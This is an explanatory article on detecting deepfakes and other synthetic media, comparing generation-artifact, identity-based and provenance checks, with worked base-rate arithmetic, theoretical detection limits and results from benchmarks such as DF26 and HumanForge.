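# Detecting synthetic media by generation artifacts, by identity and by provenance as generators improve

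## The kinds of fake, the kinds of check, and the claim to be tested

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that a generative model has made or altered. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) reserves the popular word "deepfake" for AI-made media that can give a credible false impression of who did what, when or where. Nobody has a firm count of deepfakes online, but the security firm DeepStrike estimated roughly 500,000 in 2023 and about 8 million in 2025, as cited by the computer scientist Siwei Lyu in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026).

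One can check whether a clip is genuine by looking for traces that a generator left in the pixels or sound, by comparing the clip with what is known about the person shown, or by reading a signature or watermark attached at the source. A common claim is that looking for traces becomes less reliable as generators improve, while the other two methods stay robust. Whether that is right depends partly on the kind of fake, because some fakes alter a real recording and others are generated without one.

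### What each kind of fake changes

In a face swap, software takes a genuine recording of one person and replaces their face with someone else's, keeping the rest, including the body, gestures and room. The technique originated in sexual imagery, where someone puts a victim's face into explicit material without consent. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, show the same video frame swapped with 2019 technology and with 2025 technology. They describe the 2019 swaps as low-resolution and glitchy and today's as "nearly flawless".

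A lip-sync fake changes only the mouth, to fit new speech. One such fake impersonated David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool. The underlying recording showed Taylor-Robinson himself, speaking at a conference about the health divide between the north and south of England. Somebody altered it so that he appeared to discuss "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause, and to recommend a probiotic. The clip had more than 365,000 views by the time TikTok banned the account behind it, according to *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact.

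Reenactment makes a person's face copy someone else's movements. *TriDF* (2025), a detection benchmark, defines it as the transfer of expression, head pose and eye gaze. Kling AI, which runs a video generator, offers a tool that animates a still picture with the movements from a reference video, both uploaded by the customer. The only real image of the person shown is then a photograph. Older systems such as Face2Face transferred expressions onto an existing video of the target, so the result kept some real footage.

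Fully generated video is made without an original recording. In February 2026 the Irish filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a generated fifteen-second video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. Deseret News (2026) reported that he had given ByteDance's generator Seedance 2.0 a "two line prompt". Some generators also accept a starting image, so the opening frame may be real even though the model generates everything after it.

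Cloned voices often travel with one of the other fakes. During Jimmy Kimmel's 2026 summer break, invented monologues in his voice spread on social media. The editor Jed Rosenzweig, who investigated them, told NPR's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (2026) that Kimmel vanishes after about ten seconds and the cloned voice simply runs on over news footage. The footage may well be genuine. The speech is not, and when a program makes speech from a script there is no recording under it. (Voice conversion is different: somebody really does speak the words, and the software makes that speaker sound like the target.)

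These differences affect every method of checking. In *TwinD*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) distinguish fakes that paste a generated face back into a real frame from fakes that synthesise the whole frame. They found that face detectors that did well on the first kind did much worse on the second. If the original footage survives, an investigator can look for it, as Full Fact did when it found the conference. But real footage can also help the forger. Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOTIF* that a lip-sync fake keeps the victim's identity, appearance and head motion. A comparison with the victim can therefore detect the fake only from the mouth.

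### Three checks and the question behind each

Artifact-based detection means judging media fake from traces of the generation process, without knowing who is shown. Most detectors of this type are classifiers that learn statistical differences between labelled real and fake examples. Others look for a flaw that a researcher has named in advance, such as unnatural blinking or a mouth shape that does not fit the spoken word. Norman and Farid treat these as separate families, because learned detectors struggle with unfamiliar generators and re-encoded files, while the named flaws survive re-encoding better but may disappear when the next generator fixes them. Norman and Farid's own detector also works without knowing whose face it is, since it measures how much a face's biometric signature varies within a single video and uses no stored recording of anyone. Artifact-based tools can therefore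 be used on strangers, but they cannot distinguish an actor's authorised avatar from a fraudster's, because both are generated.

Identity-anchored detection compares media with stored data about a particular protected person to check whether the media really depicts them. It covers likeness matching, which searches uploads for anything that looks or sounds like an enrolled person, real or fake, and person-of-interest (POI) authentication, which tests whether a clip agrees with a reference set of genuine recordings of the person it appears to show. In the design of Affatato and colleagues, a program turns the reference set and the suspect clip into numerical descriptions, scores their similarity, and accepts the clip only if the score is high enough. *Referee* (Boo, Lee and Lee, 2025) uses only one genuine sample. These methods don't help with invented faces, real people who never enrolled,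 or scenes without people, such as a burning building.

Provenance checks are meant to establish where a file came from, which Gazis and colleagues contrast with the more usual question of whether it looks fake. The evidence can be a signed record that accompanies the file, for which C2PA is the industry standard, or a watermark, a hidden signal in the pixels or sound that a matching decoder can read. Either has to be added at the source, by a camera maker, an editing program or the operator of a generator. The absence of both is almost no evidence either way, since an honest phone video may lack them just as a fake may. A valid record covers the file's history, so a staged event filmed with a signing camera can still have one.

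The Taylor-Robinson clip shows how much the questions behind these checks differ. An artifact detector would have to find synthetic pixels in a small area around the mouth. Likeness matching should find the clip easily, but it would find the real lecture just as easily, and a person would have to tell them apart. POI authentication would be examining the professor's own face, so it could flag only the way his lips move. A provenance check would have helped if the conference's camera had signed the original and a viewer had access to it, or if the tool that altered his mouth had marked its output.

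### Scores, thresholds and base rates

Detectors usually give each item a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the item. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also causes more false alarms, where the system flags a real item.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUC (AUROC in some papers), which doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real items falsely flagged at every threshold. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, 100% is perfect, and below 50% the detector gets the order wrong more often than right. Another common measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real items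 flagged. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of fully generated public-speaking videos, reports both.

Affatato and colleagues compute a separate AUC for each person, comparing that person's real videos with fakes of the same person, and then average over people. Artifact detectors are usually tested on a single set that mixes different people's faces, so comparing AUCs directly between the two kinds of study would not show which detector is better.

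AUC doesn't account for the base rate, the share of items that are fake, and this is a bigger problem when judging how a detector will perform in actual use. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are fake, and runs a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
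| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Of 5,085 flags, 90 are right, which is under 2%. In general, if the detector catches a share *h* of fakes, flags a share *f* of real items, and the base rate is *b*, then the share of flags that are right (the precision) is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, false alarms outnumber correct flags unless *f* is also tiny. For half its flags to be right while it still catches 90 fakes, this detector would have to cut its false alarms from one real item in 20 to about one in 1,110.

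A detector that catches 90% of fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate is respectable by laboratory standards. Its AUC is about 98% if the scores of real and fake items follow bell curves of equal width.

How often the same detector's flags are right depends on the mix of real and fake clips. On DF26, which holds 271 real clips and 2,420 fakes, it would flag 2,178 fakes and about 14 real clips, so more than 99% of its flags would be right. Hany Farid, the forensics researcher who wrote with Norman, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). At that rate, about 95% of the flags would be right. The rate of one fake in a thousand is illustrative, not measured, and the true rate surely differs between all uploads to a platform and, say, the clips that readers send to a fact-checker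 because something seemed off.

Identity checks and watermark decoders also produce false alarms. Their alarms may be more likely to be correct if fakes are more common among clips that appear to show a much-impersonated celebrity than among uploads in general. That difference is plausible but needs measuring.

### The claim as five premises

Lyu puts the case for a shift in method plainly. The flicker and the warping around eyes and jawline that once gave fakes away are gone from the best video models, he writes, and "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate". He expects defence to move to signed provenance, though he keeps a place for forensic tools, his own laboratory's among them. Boo and colleagues make a parallel argument for identity: existing detectors overfit to "transient" artifacts, whereas a genuine sample of the speaker serves as a biometric anchor. Put together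 and made explicit, the claim has five premises:

1. Better generators leave fewer usable traces.
2. Developers cannot update detectors fast enough.
3. Identity signals do not depend on the quality of the generator.
4. Signatures and watermarks do not depend on it either, and are present and intact often enough to matter.
5. The cost in privacy is acceptable.

Either of the first two parts of the claim would be enough to make artifact-based detection decay. If the traces vanish, updating detectors quickly doesn't help, and if they persist but change faster than developers can respond, the detectors in use still fail. The rest of the claim is harder to satisfy because identity and provenance must each pass separately, and a method can be completely robust but still too expensive or burdensome for people to accept.

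Human performance is weak evidence on whether traces are fading, because software can pick up patterns that no viewer sees. Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study recognised 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, against 74.5% and 69.8% on two slightly older collections, so the visible flaws seem to be disappearing. A detector would support the premise if it separated a new generator's fakes from real video less well than older fakes, even after training on the new generator's output. A detector that did well on new generators it had not trained on would be evidence against it. There is already some evidence on each side. Nine detectors built on a 2019 dataset scored AUCs between 44.0% and 69.7% on DF26, but two months later Yermakov and colleagues reached 95.8% without training on any of DF26's generators. The word "usable" also matters, because a trace that disappears when a platform compresses the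 file is of little use to the platform.

The pace of updating can be measured as the delay between a generator's release and the deployment of a detector that catches it. Yermakov and colleagues report that one training run takes about an hour on a single graphics processor. Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck, at least for a detector of that size. Somebody still has to notice that the old detector is failing, work out what to train on, and get the new version to the people who need it. Long delays after each release would support the premise. If detectors can handle generators that did not exist when they were trained, the race matters much less. The gap between the generators a detector was trained on and those it is used against is usually called generator shift.

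The argument that identity signals are independent of generator quality rests on what Norman and Farid call "a fundamental limitation of deepfakes": the person talking is not the person the video purports to show. This is true of any impersonation, but the difference may not stay measurable. Lyu expects generators to capture how a person moves, sounds and speaks across contexts, which are habits that some identity checks rely on. A good test would be to run one identity detector, unchanged, on older and newer fakes of the same people, including lip-sync and fully generated video. If the premise is right, the detector should score as well on the newer fakes as on the older ones.

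Signatures are independent of generator quality almost by definition, because the arithmetic that verifies a signature is the same for a crude picture and a perfect one. Watermarks are a harder case because they are in the pixels or the sound, which another model can redraw. Most of the doubt is about the second half of the premise. Testing it means measuring what share of files in circulation carry a record, what share of records survive an upload, and how often watermarks survive ordinary compression and deliberate attack. Successful forgeries would also count against the premise, perhaps more than removals, because they make a false history look official. Three of the seven generators in DF26 are open-source models that people can run on their own machines, where nobody else can make them mark the output. How much coverage is "enough" depends on the user. A newspaper that checks its own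 photographers' work needs only its own cameras to sign, while a platform would need marks on a large part of what strangers upload.

Measurement cannot settle whether the loss of privacy is acceptable, but facts can narrow the disagreement, including what an operator stores, for how long, who can search it, and whether anyone later uses it for another purpose. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation already applies to this kind of biometric data. Private people may have to give up more than politicians, because they may need to supply samples of their face and voice to get protection, while a politician's reference set can come from footage that is already public. Opt-in systems that keep little data and delete it promptly would strengthen the case that the loss is acceptable. Leaks and new uses of the data would weaken it, especially since a person cannot change their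 face like a password after a biometric template leaks. Likeness matching also has to examine the faces of many people who did not enrol in order to find fakes of the few who did.

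## Generation artifacts and why they might fade

An artifact is a property whose values follow a different distribution in generated media than in comparable real media because of the generation process. It can be anything a program can measure in an image, a clip or a recording, such as the number of fingers on a hand or the strength of a repeating pattern. Some real people have six fingers, so a six-fingered hand is evidence of generation only because generators have drawn such hands far more often than they occur in life.

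The condition about cause matters because collections of real and generated images can differ for reasons unrelated to how the images were made. If the real photographs mostly show dogs and the generated images mostly show cats, ear shape will separate the two collections very well, but it won't help determine whether a new picture of a cat is real.

### Visible errors, inconsistencies and statistical traces

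Some artifacts are errors that anyone can see, such as extra fingers, misshapen lips or a patch of unnatural skin. A generator learns which patterns of pixels tend to appear together and has no separate rule that a hand has five fingers. Hands bend, overlap and hide behind objects, so each small patch can look like part of a hand even when the whole hand has an extra finger. Missing blinks had a similar cause. Most published portraits show people with their eyes open, so generators trained on them had few examples of closed eyes. Developers notice these errors as easily as viewers do, and more data or a larger model often removes them. Yuan, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *Patch-Discontinuity Mining for Generalized Deepfake Detection*, write that methods built on blinking and head pose have become less effective as synthesis has improved.

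Other artifacts are inconsistencies between parts that each look fine alone. Shadows may imply two suns, or a speaker's lips may stay open during a "b" or an "m", sounds that require them to close. An image generator doesn't usually build a three-dimensional scene and work out where the light falls, so the shadows may not agree. In a lip-sync fake, the head movements still match the original speech. Norman and Farid also mention physiological signals, such as the very slight change in a living face's colour with each heartbeat. Their own detector compares a video's frames with each other, and in a face swap the similarity varies either more or less than it does in a natural face. They suggest that too much variation comes from errors in mapping one person's face onto another's, and too little from expressions that the software fails to capture.

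Statistical traces are usually invisible. The best known comes from upsampling, the process by which many generators enlarge a small grid of numbers in stages. In one common method, each number in the small grid adds a patch of weighted values to the larger one. If the patches are three pixels wide and placed two pixels apart, they overlap at every other pixel along a row. In two dimensions, each pixel receives contributions from one, two or four patches, which makes a faint checkerboard. The network can learn weights that even this out, but it often does so imperfectly. Because the pattern repeats at a fixed interval, it produces peaks at particular frequencies that software can measure.

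Face swaps leave a blending boundary where the software has smoothed the join between the generated face and the real frame. Colour and sharpness may look the same on both sides, but the fine grain can differ because one side comes from a neural network and the other from a camera. Camera sensors add noise that varies with brightness, and the camera's processing leaves regular correlations between neighbouring pixels. A generator reproduces these patterns only as far as its training rewards it for doing so. Yuan and colleagues' detector looks for breaks in these patterns between neighbouring patches of a face. A fully generated video has no such join, although its noise may still be wrong throughout.

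### How a detector learns them

The direct method is to train a neural network on images labelled real or fake. The network gives each image a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is fake. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty, which is −log *p* for a fake and −log(1 − *p*) for a real image. The penalty for a fake is about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 if *p* is 0.1. The labels don't specify what distinguishes fakes from real images, so training favours whatever property separates them most easily, because using it lowers the penalty fastest. That property may well be a quirk of the generators in the training set.

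One way around this is to train without any generator. A researcher takes a real face, makes a slightly altered copy, blends the copy back into the original and labels the result fake. The image contains no generator artifacts, so the network has to learn the traces of blending instead. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (Shuai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes such "pseudo-fakes" as an attempt to teach more generic boundaries. The method suits face swaps, but there is no obvious reason it should transfer to fully generated scenes.

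The now dominant approach starts from a large vision model already trained for another purpose, such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) describes a detector called UnivFD that leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a single linear layer on its features, which gives the detector less room to memorise one generator. Other detectors adjust a small part of the large model itself. The detector in *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Collins, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from DINOv3, which has about 300 million parameters, and its leanest version trains roughly 0.03% of them plus a small classifier. It also trains on matched pairs of a real frame and its manipulated counterpart, which share the same pose, lighting and background and so differ mostly in the manipulation.

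### Learning the wrong thing

Collins and colleagues use pairs because detectors are prone to shortcut learning, in which they learn a decision rule that works on test data collected the same way as the training data but fails on data collected differently. Ricker and colleagues give the standard example of an animal classifier that was trained on images showing cows only on grass and fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

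File format gives detectors a crude shortcut. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) points out that real photographs usually reach a dataset as JPEGs, which discard fine detail, while generated images often arrive as lossless PNGs. A detector can then score well by treating compression damage as a sign of authenticity. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports an extreme case in which every real image in a test set shared one JPEG compression table and every generated image shared another, so the file headers alone were enough to tell them apart. In GenImage, a widely used dataset with the JPEG and PNG imbalance, one detector's AUC rose after heavy compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) traces this result to the file formats. The real images were already JPEGs, so compressing the whole set initially degraded them less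 than the generated ones.

Ricker and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They trained three copies of a CLIP-based detector on the same 800 photographs and 800 images from the generator FLUX. For one copy they randomly compressed images of both classes, for another only the real images, and for the third only the fakes. When they compressed the test images, the balanced copy's scores hardly moved, while the other two drifted strongly, one towards "real" and the other towards "fake". On a scale from 0 (no systematic drift) to 2, the three copies scored 0.05, 1.06 and 0.88. An ordinary robustness test, which compresses all images equally and measures accuracy, would have made the two biased copies look much alike. None of the six published detectors they also tested was free of bias across compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to grayscale.

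Subject matter is a subtler shortcut. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) defines content bias as reliance on the scene or its meaning where either happens to correlate with authenticity. It finds that CLIP arranges images largely by meaning, as one would expect of a model that learned from captions. To test whether training on fakes removes that arrangement, Shuai and colleagues measured how much more alike CLIP's features are for two images of the same person than for images of different people. After training, the gap shrank slightly on the dataset the detector had trained on, from 0.333 to 0.317, but grew on two it had not trained on, from 0.385 to 0.398 and from 0.392 to 0.413. Images that the detector misclassified also had a larger share of their features in the directions that encode identity.

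That is a correlation, so the team also subtracted some of the identity component and trained a simple classifier on the remainder. Its score rose from 66.4 to at most 67.8 on one unfamiliar dataset and from 65.7 to at most 67.0 on the other, and removing more of the component did not reliably raise the score further. Identity seems to interfere with detection, but gains of little more than a point leave most of the difficulty unexplained, at least for a classifier this simple.

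Shortcuts make it hard to tell why a detector fails on new material. The detectors in *Fusion Under Component Failure* collapsed on a second test set of screenshots. They may have been unable to handle a new kind of image, or they may have lost the compression cue they had been using, and the results fit both explanations equally well. The same ambiguity affects the claim that traces are fading, because a detector that fails on a new generator may never have relied on traces of generation. Researchers can reduce shortcuts by re-saving all images with the same software or by matching the content of real and fake images, but *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) warns that detectors can still overfit to shortcuts that nobody has identified.

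### The argument from the limit

*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a generator's images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common class. With equal numbers of real and fake images, the best possible accuracy is 50%.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) covers the approach to that point. Its bound uses the total variation distance, or TV. Any yes-or-no test passes some share of generated items and some share of real items, and TV is the largest difference between those shares that any possible test achieves. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

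Flagging an item is itself a yes-or-no test. At any threshold, therefore, the share of fakes caught can exceed the share of real items flagged by at most TV. Plot the first share against the second, as one does to compute AUC, and the best possible curve starts at a height of TV and climbs in a straight line until it reaches 100%. Only a triangle in the top left corner, with two sides of length 1 − TV, lies above it. The area under the curve is therefore at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to

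AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.2, the triangle has an area of 0.8²/2 = 0.32, so no detector can exceed an AUC of 68%. The same reasoning limits how many fakes a detector can catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms:

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54.9% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 68.0% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 91% |

The last column is more sobering because fakes may be rare among uploads. To catch 90% of fakes with 1% false alarms, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89, so the two distributions can barely overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) restates it for images.

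The mathematics is not in dispute, but it doesn't show how large the total variation distance (TV) is now or how fast it is falling. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models reduce TV, which they call intuitive but hard to analyse precisely. They support this assumption with exact calculations for small networks trained on artificial text and with estimates for GPT-2, an early language model. In both cases, larger models came closer to the real distribution.

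Images may behave differently, because a generator has much more to get right in them. Aczel and colleagues trained generators of one design on 19 collections of small images, then trained detectors on the results. Detection was easiest for collections of moderate variety. It was harder for very simple collections, which the generator reproduced almost perfectly, and for very varied ones, where its mistakes were hard to distinguish from real differences between images. In a separate experiment on medical images, detection was also easier at 128 × 128 pixels than at 32 × 32. A frame of 1280 × 720 video has 900 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 image. None of this contradicts the theorem, but a generator may approach the point where detection is "unwinnable" slowly, or never reach it.

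Compression can make generated files harder to detect. If a platform processes real and generated files in the same way, the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions can fall but cannot rise, because anyone with the original file could apply the same processing and run the same test.

### Many samples, and whether frames count

The bound applies to a decision about one item. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replies that an investigator often has many items, such as hundreds of posts from a social media account run either by a person or by a bot. Each post is weak evidence, but TV between whole collections of *n* independent posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. If TV for a single post is δ, then for any δ above zero, some number of posts is enough to reach a given AUC. That number grows in proportion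 to 1/δ², so reducing δ from 0.2 to 0.02 means 100 times as many posts are needed.

As the theory predicts, a simple text classifier did better in one experiment when given two independent passages instead of one, with its AUC rising from 73% to 97%. Doubling the evidence would normally raise the AUC only to about 81%, if scores follow bell curves of equal width, so retraining the classifier on pairs may have helped in some other way.

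A five-second clip at 30 frames a second has 150 frames, but they are not 150 independent samples, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The theorem requires independence, a condition that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) also stresses. If the scores of any two frames have a correlation of ρ, a standard result in statistics is that averaging *n* frames reduces noise only as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent frames would. With 150 frames and an illustrative ρ of 0.9, that is about 1.1 frames. The frame-based detectors in Shykula and colleagues' study average over 32 frames. Such averaging smooths out random errors in single frames but cannot correct a mistake that all the frames share, such as one caused by unusual lighting.

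Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem, for dependent samples, adds a term to the number of samples required. This term grows with the size of each dependent group and the strength of the dependence. They had paragraphs in mind, where sentences on the same topic depend on each other but the topic changes. The frames of a single continuous shot are more like sentences on one long topic.

Norman and Farid's results give an idea of what extra frames are worth in practice. Their face-swap detector was 89.5% accurate with 500 frames and 96.6% accurate with 5,000, or nearly three minutes of video. That is a real improvement, since errors fell by two thirds. Ten times as much independent evidence, however, would have cut them to fewer than one in 10,000 on the same bell-curve assumption. (The two tests also used somewhat different sets of people.)

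It is probably better to treat a whole clip as one sample from the distribution of clips. The total variation distance (TV) between real and generated clips is at least as large as that between single frames, because a detector can ignore all frames but one. It may be much larger, since flickering, drifting faces and badly timed lips appear only across frames. Video therefore gives a detector more evidence than a still image does, but not the guarantee that comes with independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues' argument applies more directly to a channel that posts a new generated clip every day, and is much less useful to a fact-checker with one viral video.

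### Looking real to people

Viewers' growing difficulty in spotting fakes suggests that traces are fading only if TV falls as images come to look more real. It may not fall, because developers do not train generators on a measure of TV. A diffusion model, the usual basis of current image and video generators, learns by removing noise that its developers have added to real images, and the training reduces its average error over all the pixels. A faint regular pattern barely affects that average. Further tuning towards what viewers prefer does not push the model to remove a pattern that viewers cannot see, and it might even move the output away from ordinary photographs if people like their pictures brighter and smoother than life. Developers did train some older generators against a built-in detector, but this removes only the traces that the detector can find.

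Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, tested the assumption directly. They took 70,000 photographs of faces and an equal number of generated faces from each of three models, and degraded real and fake images alike to hide possible artifacts. After each treatment they trained new classifiers from scratch. If fine checkerboards were the only flaw, blurring or shrinking the images should have brought accuracy down to the 50% of pure guessing. The best classifier's accuracy was as follows:

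| What the classifier saw | StyleGAN2 | VD VAE | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| Heavily blurred image | 74.0% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
| Outlines only | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| Image shrunk to a single pixel | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |

Accuracy came close to chance only when almost nothing of the face remained. So the differences were not confined to fine texture, and a developer who removed the checkerboard pattern would still have left the outlines and the spacing of the features slightly wrong. The same split may appear in newer video, where viewers caught only a quarter of the clips that the generator LTX 2.3 made from a starting image, although that generator was among the easier ones for detectors to catch.

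The face experiment is good evidence that generated images can look real and still differ statistically from real ones, but its generators date from 2020 to 2022. Rafi and colleagues also ran the test on GenImage, which covers many kinds of object, but those results are harder to trust. Classifiers reached 59% to 69% on images shrunk to a single pixel, which contains only an average colour. The generators may get colour wrong, or the real and generated images in the dataset may differ for reasons unrelated to generation.

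A generator may also leave a trace that a deployed detector cannot use. Rafi and colleagues trained their classifiers on tens of thousands of labelled images from the same generator they tested them on. A deployed detector also faces generator shift, sometimes from models so new that nobody has collected examples of their output.

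## How artifact detectors score on newer generators

Generator shift is easiest to measure by testing old detectors on new fakes when the generator of each clip is recorded. DF26, a public-speaking benchmark by Shykula and colleagues, allows this. It starts from 271 real five-second clips, each of one person talking: 100 casual clips to camera, 100 studio interviews and 71 official statements. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote a description of each clip from four of its frames, and seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 made fakes from those descriptions. The three open-source generators (Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX 2.3) also made a second version of each clip, starting from the real video's first frame. The four commercial ones (Wan 2.6, Veo 3.1, Grok Imagine 1.0 and Kling 3.0) worked from text alone, and platform rules prevented their use for the official statements.

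The 2,420 fakes in DF26 roughly match the real clips in subject, clothing, framing and lighting, so a detector can't score well just by learning what kinds of scene are usually fake.

### Nine detectors on DF26

The team tested nine detectors from 2025 and 2026, but all of them were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. The table compares their AUCs on DF26 with those on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps, reenactments and talking faces.

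| Detector | Examines | AUC on Celeb-DF++ | AUC on DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | Sequences of frames | 94.3% | 49.8% |
| PwTF-DVD | Sequences of frames | 92.3% | 63.1% |
| GenD-PE | Single frames | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GenD-CLIP | Single frames | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| GenD-DINO | Single frames | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| DFD-HR | Single frames | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| FSFM | Single frames | 79.6% | 52.6% |
| Effort | Single frames | 78.7% | 44.0% |
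| ForAda | Single frames | 75.6% | 56.6% |

DFD-FCG scored highest on the older collection but no better than chance on the newer one, DF26. Even GenD-PE, the best detector on DF26, scored 20 points lower there than on the older collection.

These drops don't measure how much generators have improved, because the kind of fake changed along with the generator. Celeb-DF++ contains altered faces, like those in the training data, while DF26 contains whole generated scenes. A detector that looks for blending boundaries would fail on those scenes even if the generator were poor.

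Scores vary widely between generators. PwTF-DVD scored 92.9% on Wan 2.2's text-to-video clips but 26.7% on Veo 3.1's. Effort scored 13.6% on Grok Imagine, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it responds to some difference between Grok's clips and real video but tends to rate the real video as more likely to be fake. An operator couldn't fix this by reversing Effort's scores, because that would make it worse on HunyuanVideo's text-to-video clips, where its AUC is 68.8%.

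The generators that viewers prefer are not consistently harder to detect. Shykula and colleagues list each generator's rating on a public leaderboard where viewers choose between pairs of clips. Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1 have the highest ratings, and they were the two text-to-video generators on which the detector PwTF-DVD did worst. But another detector, GenD-PE, scored higher on Veo's clips (76.6%) than on those of Wan 2.2 (58.6%), which viewers rate much lower.

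### What people could see

Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study correctly identified 52.6% of DF26's fakes and wrongly called 24.0% of the real clips fake. If the fakes had looked exactly like real video, viewers would have called about 24% of those fake as well. The gap of nearly 29 points shows that people could still see something wrong in many of the clips, so describing their 52.6% success as barely above chance, as the paper does, understates how well they did. The participants were mostly students at technical universities, and they watched without sound. They caught 76.5% of Grok Imagine's clips, so the generator whose output viewers like best was also the one they most often recognised.

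One generator, LTX 2.3, did reach the 24% level expected if viewers saw no difference. When it worked from a real first frame, viewers recognised 25.2% of its clips. Three of the nine detectors still scored about 80% on the same clips (PwTF-DVD 79.5%, GenD-PE 81.5% and DFD-HR 83.8%). These detectors were trained on altered faces made in 2019 or earlier, yet they detected something in a 2026 generator's output that people could not.

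The detectors may be picking up on an artifact of the file, such as its bitrate. The team re-encoded the real clips but released the generated ones unchanged, and the open-source generators' files have much lower bitrates. LTX's clips made from a starting frame average 0.91 megabits per second, against 3.26 for the real clips. But bitrate can't be the whole explanation, because HunyuanVideo's clips made from a starting frame have an even lower bitrate, and the same three detectors scored only 41.9%, 64.8% and 61.3% on them. Frame rate is another possible cue. Wan 2.2 produces 16 frames a second where most of the others produce 24, and PwTF-DVD, which analyses changes over time, scored highest on Wan's clips.

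### Retraining with a few dozen clips

To find out how much of the failure came from old training data, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE from its general-purpose pretrained model. They used only the official statements, with fakes from a single open-source generator, and tested the result on the casual clips and interviews. The training set was tiny, at 71 real videos and 71 fakes. For the commercial generators, none of which supplied any training clips, the AUCs were:

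| Training fakes | Grok Imagine | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Kling 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (original) | 66.5% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 71.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 69.9% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 50.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 65.5% |

Training with HunyuanVideo clips improved the detector by 30 points on Grok Imagine and 19 on Veo. Most likely, some newer generators share traces that the detector couldn't have learned from FaceForensics++. The detector can't have improved by learning that fakes have low bitrates, because Grok's and Veo's files have bitrates close to those of the real files, and Wan 2.6's are higher.

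In the other rows, training on Wan 2.2 did not improve detection of its successor, Wan 2.6. Training on LTX 2.3 lowered the average over all the generators by nearly four points, and no choice of training clips improved detection of Kling. Shykula and colleagues conclude that legacy training data explains much of the original failure, which seems right for Grok Imagine and Veo. But training on newer generators succeeded in only one of three tries, so it is not a reliable fix.

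This result bears on the premise that developers cannot update detectors fast enough, because HunyuanVideo 1.5 came out in November 2025, before any of the four commercial generators in DF26. A developer who trained on it that month would have had a detector for Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 on the day each appeared. But developers had no way of knowing then that HunyuanVideo was the right generator to train on.

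### Training on one generator and testing on fifteen

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale in *HumanForge*. Their benchmark has 18,849 generated videos of people and about 2,000 real ones, split into 16 sets by generator and task. The tasks are matching a speaker's lips to a recording, making a dancer follow a sequence of poses, showing people handling objects, and generating video from a written description. They trained seven detectors on each set in turn and tested them on all 16. They report plain accuracy, so random guessing would score 50%.

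The two best detectors, OmniAID and Effort, averaged 99.8% and 99.7% on unseen clips from the set they were trained on. They averaged 62.8% and 60.7% on the other 15 sets, where the remaining five detectors scored between 52% and 59%.

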